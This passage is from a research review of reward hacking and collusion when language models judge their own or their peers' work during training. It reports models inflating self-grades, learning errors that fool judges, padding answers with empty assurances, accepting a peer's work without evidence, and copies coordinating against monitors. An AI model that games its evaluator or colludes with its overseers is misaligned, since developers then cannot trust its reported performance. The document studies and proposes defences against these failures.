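The left-hand part changes which answers the policy writes, while the right-hand part changes the judge so that the same answers score higher. A procedure that treats each score as a fixed number uses only the left-hand part, so its updates don't directly train the judge to be lenient.

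The judge can still drift as the shared weights change, but the theory doesn't determine the direction. A policy that earns reward by insisting that its solutions are correct might also become more likely to call a solution correct when it judges one, while a policy that gets better at mathematics might judge it more strictly.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, found that training a model as a judge can also change how well it answers. Their model both solves tasks and reviews a peer's work. When they trained only the calls involved in reviewing, its success on its own tasks fell from 85.8% to 80.8% after four updates. When they also rewarded correct solutions, success was 86.7%. This doesn't establish that the reverse happens, with training on answers making a judge lenient. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a live and a frozen judge, which suggests that the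 effect can be small.

### When the judge already misses the error

Collusion can arise without trained grades or drift if the judge accepts some wrong answers from the start, because the policy only has to produce more of them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. It then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked the results against an answer key not used in training.

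The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou gave the original, frozen judge wrong answers from before and after a round of training. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65% on the earlier answers to 89% on the later ones. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with wrong arithmetic, rather than padded with flattery. In a control run that used the same algorithm but rewarded agreement with the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

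How large can such a gap get? If a is the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, the pass rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy, because only wrong answers can fool the judge. At an accuracy of 0.21 the maximum is 0.79, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84, the maximum 0.16 and the gap 0.09. The large gap therefore depends on a policy that is usually wrong, which fairly describes a model at the edge of its ability but not one on easy material. Even then, the inflation doesn't always occur. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

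The same thing can happen without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed hidden tests by 0.20. When the judge could pick the program it rated highest out of 16, the excess was 0.59, while the share that passed the tests barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.29. Selecting programs with errors that the judge already missed was enough to widen the gap.

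Zhou also asked whether the judge lacked the ability to spot the errors. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, but accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It could solve the problems, but the answer it was judging swayed its verdict. A judge that commits to its own answer first accepts a wrong one only if it independently makes the same mistake, so the protection depends on how often the policy and judge share mistakes.

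### How far related models share mistakes

A judge probably shares more blind spots with a closely related model than with an unrelated one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found substantially more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

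*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports more mixed evidence on kinship among models that judge between pairs of answers. The researchers had predicted that judges from the same model family would share more errors than judges from different families. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.19 higher within families on one dataset, but 0.08 lower on another.

They found a good deal of shared error between unrelated judges, however. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much evidence as

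n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. With an average correlation of 0.21, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and each chose correctly on 91–93% of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

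Some of the errors that judges share may come from the rubrics or labels rather than from the judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors when applying rubrics. It lists three possible explanations: shared training, unstated conventions in the rubrics, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the labels. If a label is wrong, two judges that answer correctly will both be marked wrong.

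For a policy under training, though, whether judges share blind spots matters more than why. In Zhou's study, the wrong answers that the policy learned from its own verdicts also fooled judges from other model families. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A panel that accepted an answer only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all agreed still let through 55% of the wrong ones. Using a judge from the same family probably makes shared blind spots worse, but choosing one from another company gives only limited protection.

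### Whether judges favour their own answers

Researchers have also reported self-preference, a tendency of language models to rate their own answers above other models'. If this is a bias, a policy judged by a copy of itself would start with an unearned advantage. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' true quality.

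Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that correcting for quality isn't enough. A model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it is also likely to misjudge answers to those questions, whoever wrote them. Their control keeps the question and replaces the judge's own wrong answer with one from another model. Only the difference between the judge's preferences for the two wrong answers counts as favouring itself.

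The control removes much of the apparent bias. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B put an average probability of 33.5% on its own wrong answers but a higher one on other models' wrong answers, so its self-preference was −7.6 points. The figure fell from 35.3% to 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout and, on a test of general helpfulness, from 43.5% to 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance in the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated. So most of the evidence for self-preference is partly evidence of poor judging, but some models do seem to favour their own answers.

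Even a real bias may influence training less than one would think. In the training round described at the start, all the answers in a group come from the policy. If the judge adds 0.1 to every answer's reward, the group's mean also rises by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same. The reported reward is then too high, but the bias has no effect on the policy's update. It affects training only if some of the policy's answers get a larger bonus than others, for instance because they are more typical of its style.

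### Whether copies would coordinate

Nothing described so far requires the judge to identify whose work it is judging. A more capable judge might recognise the policy as a copy of itself and deliberately approve its work. Researchers have long disputed whether AI systems would collude this way, because many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another.

Eric Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion very unlikely. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which restates a case from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier: the systems are few and similar, can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, see each other's actions, and know all this. Collusion is also easier when it can succeed without every system taking part. He points out that designers can instead use many different systems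 with conflicting objectives and narrow channels of communication, where a single honest critic can expose a deceptive answer. Designers already have reasons to do this, since varied proposals and independent critics improve answers.

Critics reply that sufficiently intelligent systems that all stand to gain from cooperating would find a way to do so that the designers had not thought of. Drexler considers this too general. He claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, and one failed arrangement doesn't refute that. This seems logically right, but a developer still needs to know whether a particular arrangement prevents collusion.

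A more specific objection is that copies of a model could collude without exchanging messages. If two copies in separate rooms grade each other's essays, each may reason that the other will decide as it does. If it grades leniently, its copy probably will too, and both will get high marks. This requires the model to treat its copy's choice as tied to its own, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained model won't. Copies also start with the same knowledge and preferences, so they have little to negotiate.

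Drexler largely accepts the point about copies. He would count several copies as one source of information, so their agreement adds no information. Developers can also limit what the copies learn about their situation, which blocks any plan that depends on new shared knowledge. They can rerun a copy from a saved state with altered inputs to see whether its account changes. They can also use systems that aren't copies of each other for opposing roles, such as designer and tester.

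These replies may be enough to defend his general position, but they give little reassurance about a model that judges itself. Such a model is paired with its own copy over many rounds of training, which is close to the conditions he lists as favouring collusion. The findings on correlated errors also cast doubt on his remedy, because systems from different companies may be less diverse than they appear.

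### How peers learn to approve each other's work

Apparent collusion can also arise when each party only responds to its own incentives. Luo and colleagues studied a game, designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents running the same model each solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving its peer's complete work log. In the main version, the logs run to thousands of characters but the agents can send only about a thousand, so a complete log never arrives and the rule requires rejection.

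In the game, however, each agent gets 10 points when its verdict on a peer's work matches the truth. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting without evidence earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. The agents were right about 87% of the time, which makes accepting worth about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3.

One might add a penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues work this out on a scale where a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. Accepting without evidence still pays more if

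p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > (1 − p) − p

which holds as long as λ is below (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Chance that the peer is right | Points for accepting | Points for rejecting | Penalty λ needed to make rejection pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.87 | 8.7 | 1.3 | about 11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

The penalty has to grow without limit as the agents improve, because an agent that follows the rule is marked wrong more and more often.

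The agents learned this during the game from feedback that accumulated in their memory, while their weights stayed fixed. None accepted without the raw log in the first episode. After a few rejections that the game marked as wrong, one wrote to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Over ten episodes with the base model, Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes.

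Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a reward that depended on evidence. Without the log, accepting earned −1 and rejecting earned 0, whether or not the peer was right. With the log, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so rejecting everything wasn't the best policy. The agents still saw the game's original, misleading feedback. After training, joint acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, and task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%. In a version where the log could be sent, the trained model accepted work about as often as the base model once the complete log had arrived.

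The test used ten held-out sequences of tasks in a single environment, and a simple program could check whether the log had arrived. A reviewer judging whether an argument is convincing has no such check.

Another result suggests that the base agents had no agreement to favour each other. When Luo and colleagues paired a base agent with a trained one that nearly always refused to accept without the log, the base agent still accepted without it in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also a base agent. This makes sense because, under the game's rules, an agent's verdict affects only the points for that verdict, and accepting earns points whatever the peer does.

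### Telling the processes apart

If rewards rise during training but quality stays flat, a set of answers and a copy of the judge saved at the start can help a developer tell whether the judge or the answers changed. Suppose the average score has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. If the current judge gives the old answers 0.9 and the saved judge gives the new answers 0.6, the judge has changed. If the current judge still gives the old answers 0.6 and the saved judge gives the new ones 0.9, the answers have changed and the judge hasn't.

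| Process | Current judge on old answers | Saved judge on new answers | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained grades | Score rises | Score stays flat | The rise stops when the update leaves out the grade's tokens |
| Shared weights | Score rises | Score stays flat | The rise continues without the grade's tokens, but stops with a frozen judge |
| Shared blind spots | Score stays flat | Score rises | An answer key shows that the judge accepts more wrong answers |
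| Deliberate coordination | Either | Either | The verdict on the same text depends on who the judge thinks wrote it and what is at stake |

Real training runs may mix these processes. Both scores then rise, and the developer has to estimate how much each contributes. Zhou's experiment with the frozen judge is one half of the comparison, and its result points to shared blind spots.

Deliberate coordination is the hardest to establish. Showing the judge the same answer twice, once labelled as its own and once as another model's, isn't enough. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels bias judges anyway, so a difference in scores could reflect that bias rather than a plan. Favouritism that appeared only when a lenient verdict benefited the judge or its copy would be stronger evidence. Even that test works only if the model doesn't realise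 it is being tested, since otherwise it could grade honestly until the test is over.

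## Experiments in which the model grades its own answers

Rentschler and Roberts found that a language model that grades its own work can learn about as well as one trained on an answer key. Zhou found that such a model can learn little except how to get high grades, although both trained small Qwen3 models on the same collection of school mathematics problems. Much seems to depend on whether the model can still increase its reward by getting better at the task.

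### When training reinforces the grade

Africa and Ting made the simplest comparison. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The runs differed in whether the model graded itself and in what set the reward:

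| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | External score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | About 0.92 |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same two prompts, one for the answer and one for the grade. The 0.55 therefore measures how much the model overrates its summaries when the grade doesn't affect its reward. The other 0.37 appears only when the grade sets the reward, so it is the best available estimate of how much that incentive adds to the overrating.

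Both figures depend on ROUGE, a score that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score well below 1, so a model that fairly gives it 0.8 will look overconfident. Using ROUGE therefore probably exaggerates the inflation in both conditions, but it shouldn't create the difference between them.

Inflation is the average grade minus the average true score, so it also rises when the summaries get worse. Llama's summaries scored about 0.20 under the external reward and about 0.05 when its own grade was the reward. If the summaries in the Honest condition also scored about 0.20, their average grade was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 in Selfgrade. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the 0.37 rise in inflation, and worse summaries for the other 0.15. The model's stake in its grades may not have made the summaries worse,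 because Selfgrade also removes the external reward. Without that reward, only the model's own grades could favour good summaries over bad ones.

In both conditions, the update covers the grade's tokens as well as the answer's. This has no systematic effect in the Honest condition, because once the model has written a summary, its reward is the same whatever grade follows, and the pushes towards different grades cancel out on average. In Selfgrade, a higher grade always brings a higher reward. The experiment therefore tests trained grades, the most direct of the four routes to collusion. Africa and Ting did not run a version in which the grade set the reward but its tokens were left out of the update, so we can't tell from their results how much inflation the other routes would have produced.

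The inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In the Honest condition it was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on an ambiguous task, so the certain reward from a high grade outweighs it earlier in training. The smaller inflation could also be a result of the model's accuracy. A model that always gives itself 1.0 has an inflation of one minus its accuracy, so if it classifies 80% of reviews correctly, its inflation can't exceed 0.20. The figures could therefore differ widely between the three tasks even if the model gave itself full marks on all of them.

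Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may collect reward from honest work and from inflation at once. But Mistral may just have kept an ability it started with, since nothing in the reward pushed its accuracy down. Africa and Ting do not report how many times they repeated each run, so it is hard to judge how much these numbers would vary.

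### A judge that taught mathematics, for a while

Rentschler and Roberts did not use the judge's verdict to update the model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. A live judge received the problem, the model's full solution and the final answer taken from it, but not the correct answer. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% within a short run. Averaged over six runs, it stayed close to that of a model rewarded with 1 for matching the answer key and 0 otherwise.

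A model that gets 30% of problems right can teach itself to get 90%, even if it judges its own solutions far too leniently, because the procedure only compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for a correct solution and 0.6 for a wrong one. It would accept both, but the rewards are the logarithms of those probabilities, −0.22 and −0.51, so training favours the correct solution. The speed of the improvement suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed to learn to use it consistently.

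Final accuracy depended heavily on the choice of policy and less on the choice of judge. The researchers attributed this to checking an answer being easier than solving the problem. But they also saw the Qwen policy's accuracy peak and then begin to decline when SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 was the frozen judge, an early sign of trouble.

Rentschler and Roberts then returned to the live self-judge and trained for much longer. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances of correctness and the final answer repeated over and over. They attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever one is asked to confirm.

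Because the judge in the long run was live, it may have grown more lenient, the solutions may have become better at fooling it, or both. Scoring the late solutions with a saved copy of the early judge would have helped to separate the two effects, but nobody did this. Accuracy also fell under frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma judges, so it can fall even when the judge doesn't change. In those runs, blind spots that the policy could find, and may have shared, were enough to cause the decline.

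When the researchers averaged the rewards from the live Qwen judge and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral judges, the reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned to produce empty forms of reasoning that most of the judges rewarded.

Giving the judge a small amount of ground truth worked much better. On a random fraction of prompts, the judge's input included the correct answer when it graded the policy's solution. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did. Rentschler and Roberts think that the prompts with answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

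The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why 1% was enough. In an invented example, the judge gives a wrong but well-padded solution a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and an honest, correct one 0.90, so the trick gains about 0.05 in log-probability. When the judge is shown the answer, the probabilities become 0.0001 and 0.99, so the trick loses about 9.2. Averaged over 99 ordinary prompts and one with the answer shown, the gain is about 0.053 and the loss about 0.092, so the trick lowers the average reward. With plain probabilities as the reward, the loss would average only about 0.01, and the trick would still raise the average reward. The example suggests that the 1% figure might not carry over to a pass-or-fail reward.

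### How far a judge can overstate accuracy

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B, answering without written reasoning, came to accept 94% of its own answers although only about 20% were correct. The ceiling on such a gap follows from counting the answers that pass. With a, f and m again standing for the policy's accuracy, the judge's false-positive rate and the share of correct answers it rejects, the pass rate is

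p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

The gap between the judge's pass rate p and the actual accuracy a is largest when the judge accepts every answer, which makes the gap 1 − a. Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge passed 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of correct and wrong answers gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, the pass rate Zhou observed. After training, in one of three runs, the judge passed 96.5% of correct answers and 90.6% of wrong ones, so its approval barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

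A larger model did not help much when it also judged its own answers. Zhou trained four sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on 128 questions, with these averages over three runs:

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers accepted before | Pass rate after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.635 |
| 4 billion | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
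| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.620 |
| 14 billion | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.531 |

The eight-billion-parameter model started as the strictest judge and ended with the highest pass rate. A frozen copy of its starting version accepted 44% of the wrong answers written before a round of training and 93% of the wrong answers written afterward. A low initial false-positive rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low, because it is measured on answers the policy wrote before training began to favor those that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

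Some settings showed little effect. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge slightly understated its accuracy, with a gap of −0.04. Inflation was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers than when Qwen did, and Llama had also accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at the start. Hard problems don't necessarily produce a large gap either. On the two hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched on had an accuracy of 0.64 and a gap of only 0.09 before any training on its own verdicts.

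To estimate the danger before training, Zhou multiplies the initial false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong, f(1 − a). For Qwen3-4B without reasoning, this is 0.651 × 0.791, or about 0.51. The score ranked the settings by severity roughly correctly, but it is a poor predictor of an individual run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, Zhou ran the same training five times, changing only the random seed. In three runs the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, and the judge's false-positive rate from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two it ended at 0.60 and 0.64. Accuracy stayed near 0.24 in all five.

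The clean runs began with the same model, judge and incentive as the others, which suggests that the policy has to happen to produce a convincing kind of error before training can reinforce it. Each run had only two iterations, though, so the clean ones might also have become inflated with more training. Answers grew longer in the three inflated Gemma runs, but Qwen's newly accepted errors were shorter than before, so a developer couldn't rely on length to detect the problem.

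### Why other judges accepted the same errors

After Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts, its wrong answers fooled Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, as well as the Llama and Gemma judges. Qwen3-14B's false-positive rate rose from 57% to 77%. Three judges from different families newly accepted 255 of the wrong answers unanimously. For 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the wrong answer that Qwen3-4B gave before training.

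The 55% of wrong answers that got past the unanimous panel came from the best of three runs. The average was 65%, up from 44% before training. Correlated judgement explains part of the failure. Before training, three independent judges with the same individual error rates would have jointly accepted about 24% of wrong answers, so the actual 44% reflects a good deal of shared error. But after training in the 55% run, independent judges would still have accepted 47%:

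0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 0.47

By then each judge had become so easy to fool that even independent mistakes would not have saved the panel.

Zhou then rewarded the policy for satisfying the whole panel. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no role in the reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge alone left a gap of about 0.40. Rentschler and Roberts's averaged judges failed in much the same way, though averaging is easier for a policy to exploit because a high score from one judge can offset a low score from another.

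Zhou argues on theoretical grounds that every judge in such a panel responds to how plausible an answer looks. If some quality of an answer makes every judge more likely to accept it, the panel also becomes more likely to accept it under any voting rule where changing a no vote to yes never turns an acceptance into a rejection. A stricter rule can lower the initial acceptance rate, but the policy can still raise that rate by making its answers more plausible. The argument would not apply if one judge relied on something else, such as the result of running the code it was judging.

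Self-grading has a similar weakness on code, even before training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent coding problems, with its reasoning switched on, and judged them without running the code. It accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs, and the gap between its verdicts and the results of hidden tests was 0.275. A panel of that model, a larger Qwen and Gemma unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

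The wording of a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts more than the quality of the work does. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B choose among 16 programs for each problem. With a strict prompt, its acceptance rate for the programs it chose was 0.11 below the share that passed the hidden tests, and with a lenient prompt it was 0.72 above that share. The programs were the same under both prompts, and the judge had no stake in the outcome.

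### Making the judge commit to an answer

Zhou's judge had a false-positive rate of 0.719 when its instructions only told it to solve the problem, and 0.012 when it had to write its own answer first. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases, and Zhou proposes a test of whether seeing it influenced the judge's calculation.

Suppose a judge solves each problem independently and accepts a candidate answer only if it exactly matches the judge's own. It can then accept a wrong answer only on problems it also gets wrong, so if it solves a share s of the problems on which the policy is wrong, its false-positive rate can't exceed 1 − s. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at 0.07. Its false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

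The method also worked as a reward. The judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy was rewarded when its answer matched the judge's. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from the Qwen policy. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen as the judge, the false-positive rate stayed around 0.005 in all three of Zhou's runs, including repeats of two seeds that had shown inflation under the ordinary judge.

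This is probably the strongest result in the study, but it depends on an unusual difference in ability. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy solved about 20% because it was kept from reasoning. In most cases where a developer would want a model to judge itself, the policy is already working at its full ability and the judge is no better. If the judge solves the same share of problems as the policy, its limit of 1 − s is no lower than the old ceiling of 1 − a. The judge would still do better than this limit whenever its mistakes differed from the policy's, but a copy of the policy is unlikely to make different mistakes.

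On the coding problems, asking the judge to commit to its own solution first didn't help when the judge couldn't do the task. With 16 programs to choose from, this requirement slightly widened the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.588 to 0.637. It narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, which is better at programming. Qwen3-14B, a stronger judge, did about as well as Qwen3-8B.

The new reward produced honest scores, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat. Even a reward based on the answer key raised it by only 0.03. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match. A judge can commit to a number before reading a solution, but a summary or a piece of advice has no obvious equivalent.

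### Rewards from the model's own majority vote

A model can also grade its own answers by majority vote. For example, it writes 16 solutions to a problem, and each solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. No judge reads the solutions, so a solution cannot raise its reward by claiming to be correct. But if the most common answer is wrong, every solution that gives it still receives full reward.

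Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time on half the problems, and no wrong answer more than 15% of the time. On the other half, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough votes, the most common answer is right on the first half and wrong on the second. If training continues until the policy always gives that answer, its accuracy becomes 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, which raises overall accuracy from 35% to 50%.

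Accuracy rose from 35% to 50% without any labels. But the policy no longer gives any of the correct answers it used to give on the second half. All 16 solutions now agree, so each earns a reward of 1 and has an advantage of zero, which leaves no signal for further training. The average reward is 1 while accuracy is 0.5, the largest gap the formula allows.

Rewarding the majority answer helps when the policy's correct answers agree and its mistakes are scattered. It does harm when the policy keeps making the same mistake. In the worst case, the policy learns to give one easy answer to every question, which guarantees agreement. Experimenters have reported early gains from such rewards, followed in some settings by reward hacking or collapse.

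### What happens without any criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal study in which a model graded its answers with no right answer to compare them with. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with two billion parameters, on 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, such as whether it has feelings, what risks AI poses, and how it would resolve a moral dilemma. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no guidance about what deserved a high score.

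In half of the 60 runs, the model was asked to grade its response. In the other half, it was told that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself, then asked, "What reward do you want to give yourself from 0 to 9?" The reply containing the rating was rewarded only for naming a valid number, so a 9 earned that reply no more than a 2. This largely prevents the model from learning to inflate its grades in the way Africa and Ting's models did, although the judge still shared the policy's weights, so its grading could change as they were trained.

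The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models that behaved very differently. Some professed bliss or love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained versions claimed various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. At least one learned to praise itself, calling its answer a complete draft worth a "full Band 10/10". This resembles the empty assurances in Rentschler and Roberts's long run, though here nobody had asked for a correct answer.

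The model graded its own answers generously even before training. When Zhong asked the untrained model for grades, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. A judge this generous can give top marks to many different kinds of answer, so small chance differences early in a run may decide which kind training reinforces. The judge's grading may also shift as the answers change. Runs with random scores would help show how much of the divergence reflects anything that could be called the model's preferences.

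Zhong describes the work as "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to have feelings or be conscious hard to interpret. The study also had no external measure of quality, so it can't show grade inflation in the strict sense. Its clearest lesson is that when a model both sets and applies the standard, even the direction of training may depend on the random seed.

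### When self-grading helps

The formula for the pass rate shows why two studies of the same mathematics problems could get such different results. If t = 1 − m is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises the pass rate by t − f points. Raising the judge's false-positive rate by one point, as more persuasive wrong answers would, raises the pass rate by 1 − a points. At the start of Zhou's main experiment, t − f was 0.31 and 1 − a was 0.79, so an extra point of false positives raised the pass rate more than twice as much as an extra point of accuracy. By the end of the 55% run, an extra point of accuracy raised the pass rate by only 0.06 points.

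These values do not measure how easily training can change accuracy or persuasiveness. In Zhou's setting, the small improvement under the answer key suggests that accuracy was very hard to change, because the policy could not reason through the problems. In Rentschler and Roberts's setting, the policy could, and it passed 90% with either the answer key or the self-judge. A self-judge seems to work as long as it can distinguish better answers from worse ones and the policy can find better answers. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, making its errors more convincing may be the easiest way left to increase its reward.

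High accuracy gives some protection, but Zhou's estimate of the maximum gap uses accuracy before training, so it assumes that accuracy won't fall. In Rentschler and Roberts's long run, accuracy did fall, from a level at which the maximum gap would have been less than 0.10. Their reward also depended on the probability of "Yes" rather than a simple pass or fail, so padding could raise it even for a correct solution. Training could therefore encourage padding long before it encouraged wrong answers. As the reasoning decayed and accuracy fell, the reward could be inflated further.

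The length of training therefore matters, because a short run can end with excellent results before the collapse begins. The three generations of self-rewarding training that Yuan and colleagues reported may have been too few to show it. A developer who has labelled problems can stop training when accuracy on them begins to drop, but Rentschler and Roberts point out that this leaves the judge's weakness in place. Longer training is not always worse, though. In Zhou's study, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed roughly flat over five iterations.

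Self-grading is harder to check on ambiguous tasks, such as summaries or moral questions, which have no single right answer. The judge can't commit to a matching answer in advance, and nobody can calculate the gap exactly. Developers most want models to judge themselves on these tasks, since a program can already grade arithmetic. Showing the judge the correct answer on a few prompts worked well in mathematics, where the prompts with and without answers were the same kind of problem. It is uncertain whether showing it the answers to a few arithmetic problems would make a judge grade essays accurately.

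## Experiments in which the model writes its own criteria, tasks or tests

When a model grades its own answers, the risk is that it grades them wrongly, but a model that writes the scoring rule can raise its reward even if every grade is correct. If its rubric requires only that an essay have a title and three paragraphs, an honest judge must give full marks to any bad essay that has them. A stricter judge wouldn't help, because the rubric itself is lenient.

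*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that a Claude Sonnet model wrote for a question about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The question asked for a single definite probability that the drug prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents supplied with it gave no such figure and reported that there were no trials on preventing infection. The rubric nevertheless offered 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a probability of zero, and 15 for avoiding any hedging. A second model wrote an answer to suit the rubric, claiming 0.0%. The judge followed the rubric and gave this answer 100 points, while an honest answer explaining that the documents supported no figure got 36.

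### Telling a lenient rule from a lenient judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured errors in judging separately from faults in the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric from an existing dataset. One model judged the answers during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement about a criterion came from the judging rather than the criterion. To look for faults in the rubrics, the panel also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

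When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, much of the apparent progress was not real. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often a criterion had two parts, and the judge credited it when the response met only one. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

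But the stronger judge did not fix the rubrics. In the medical run with that judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and as the answers grew longer, they contained more false claims.

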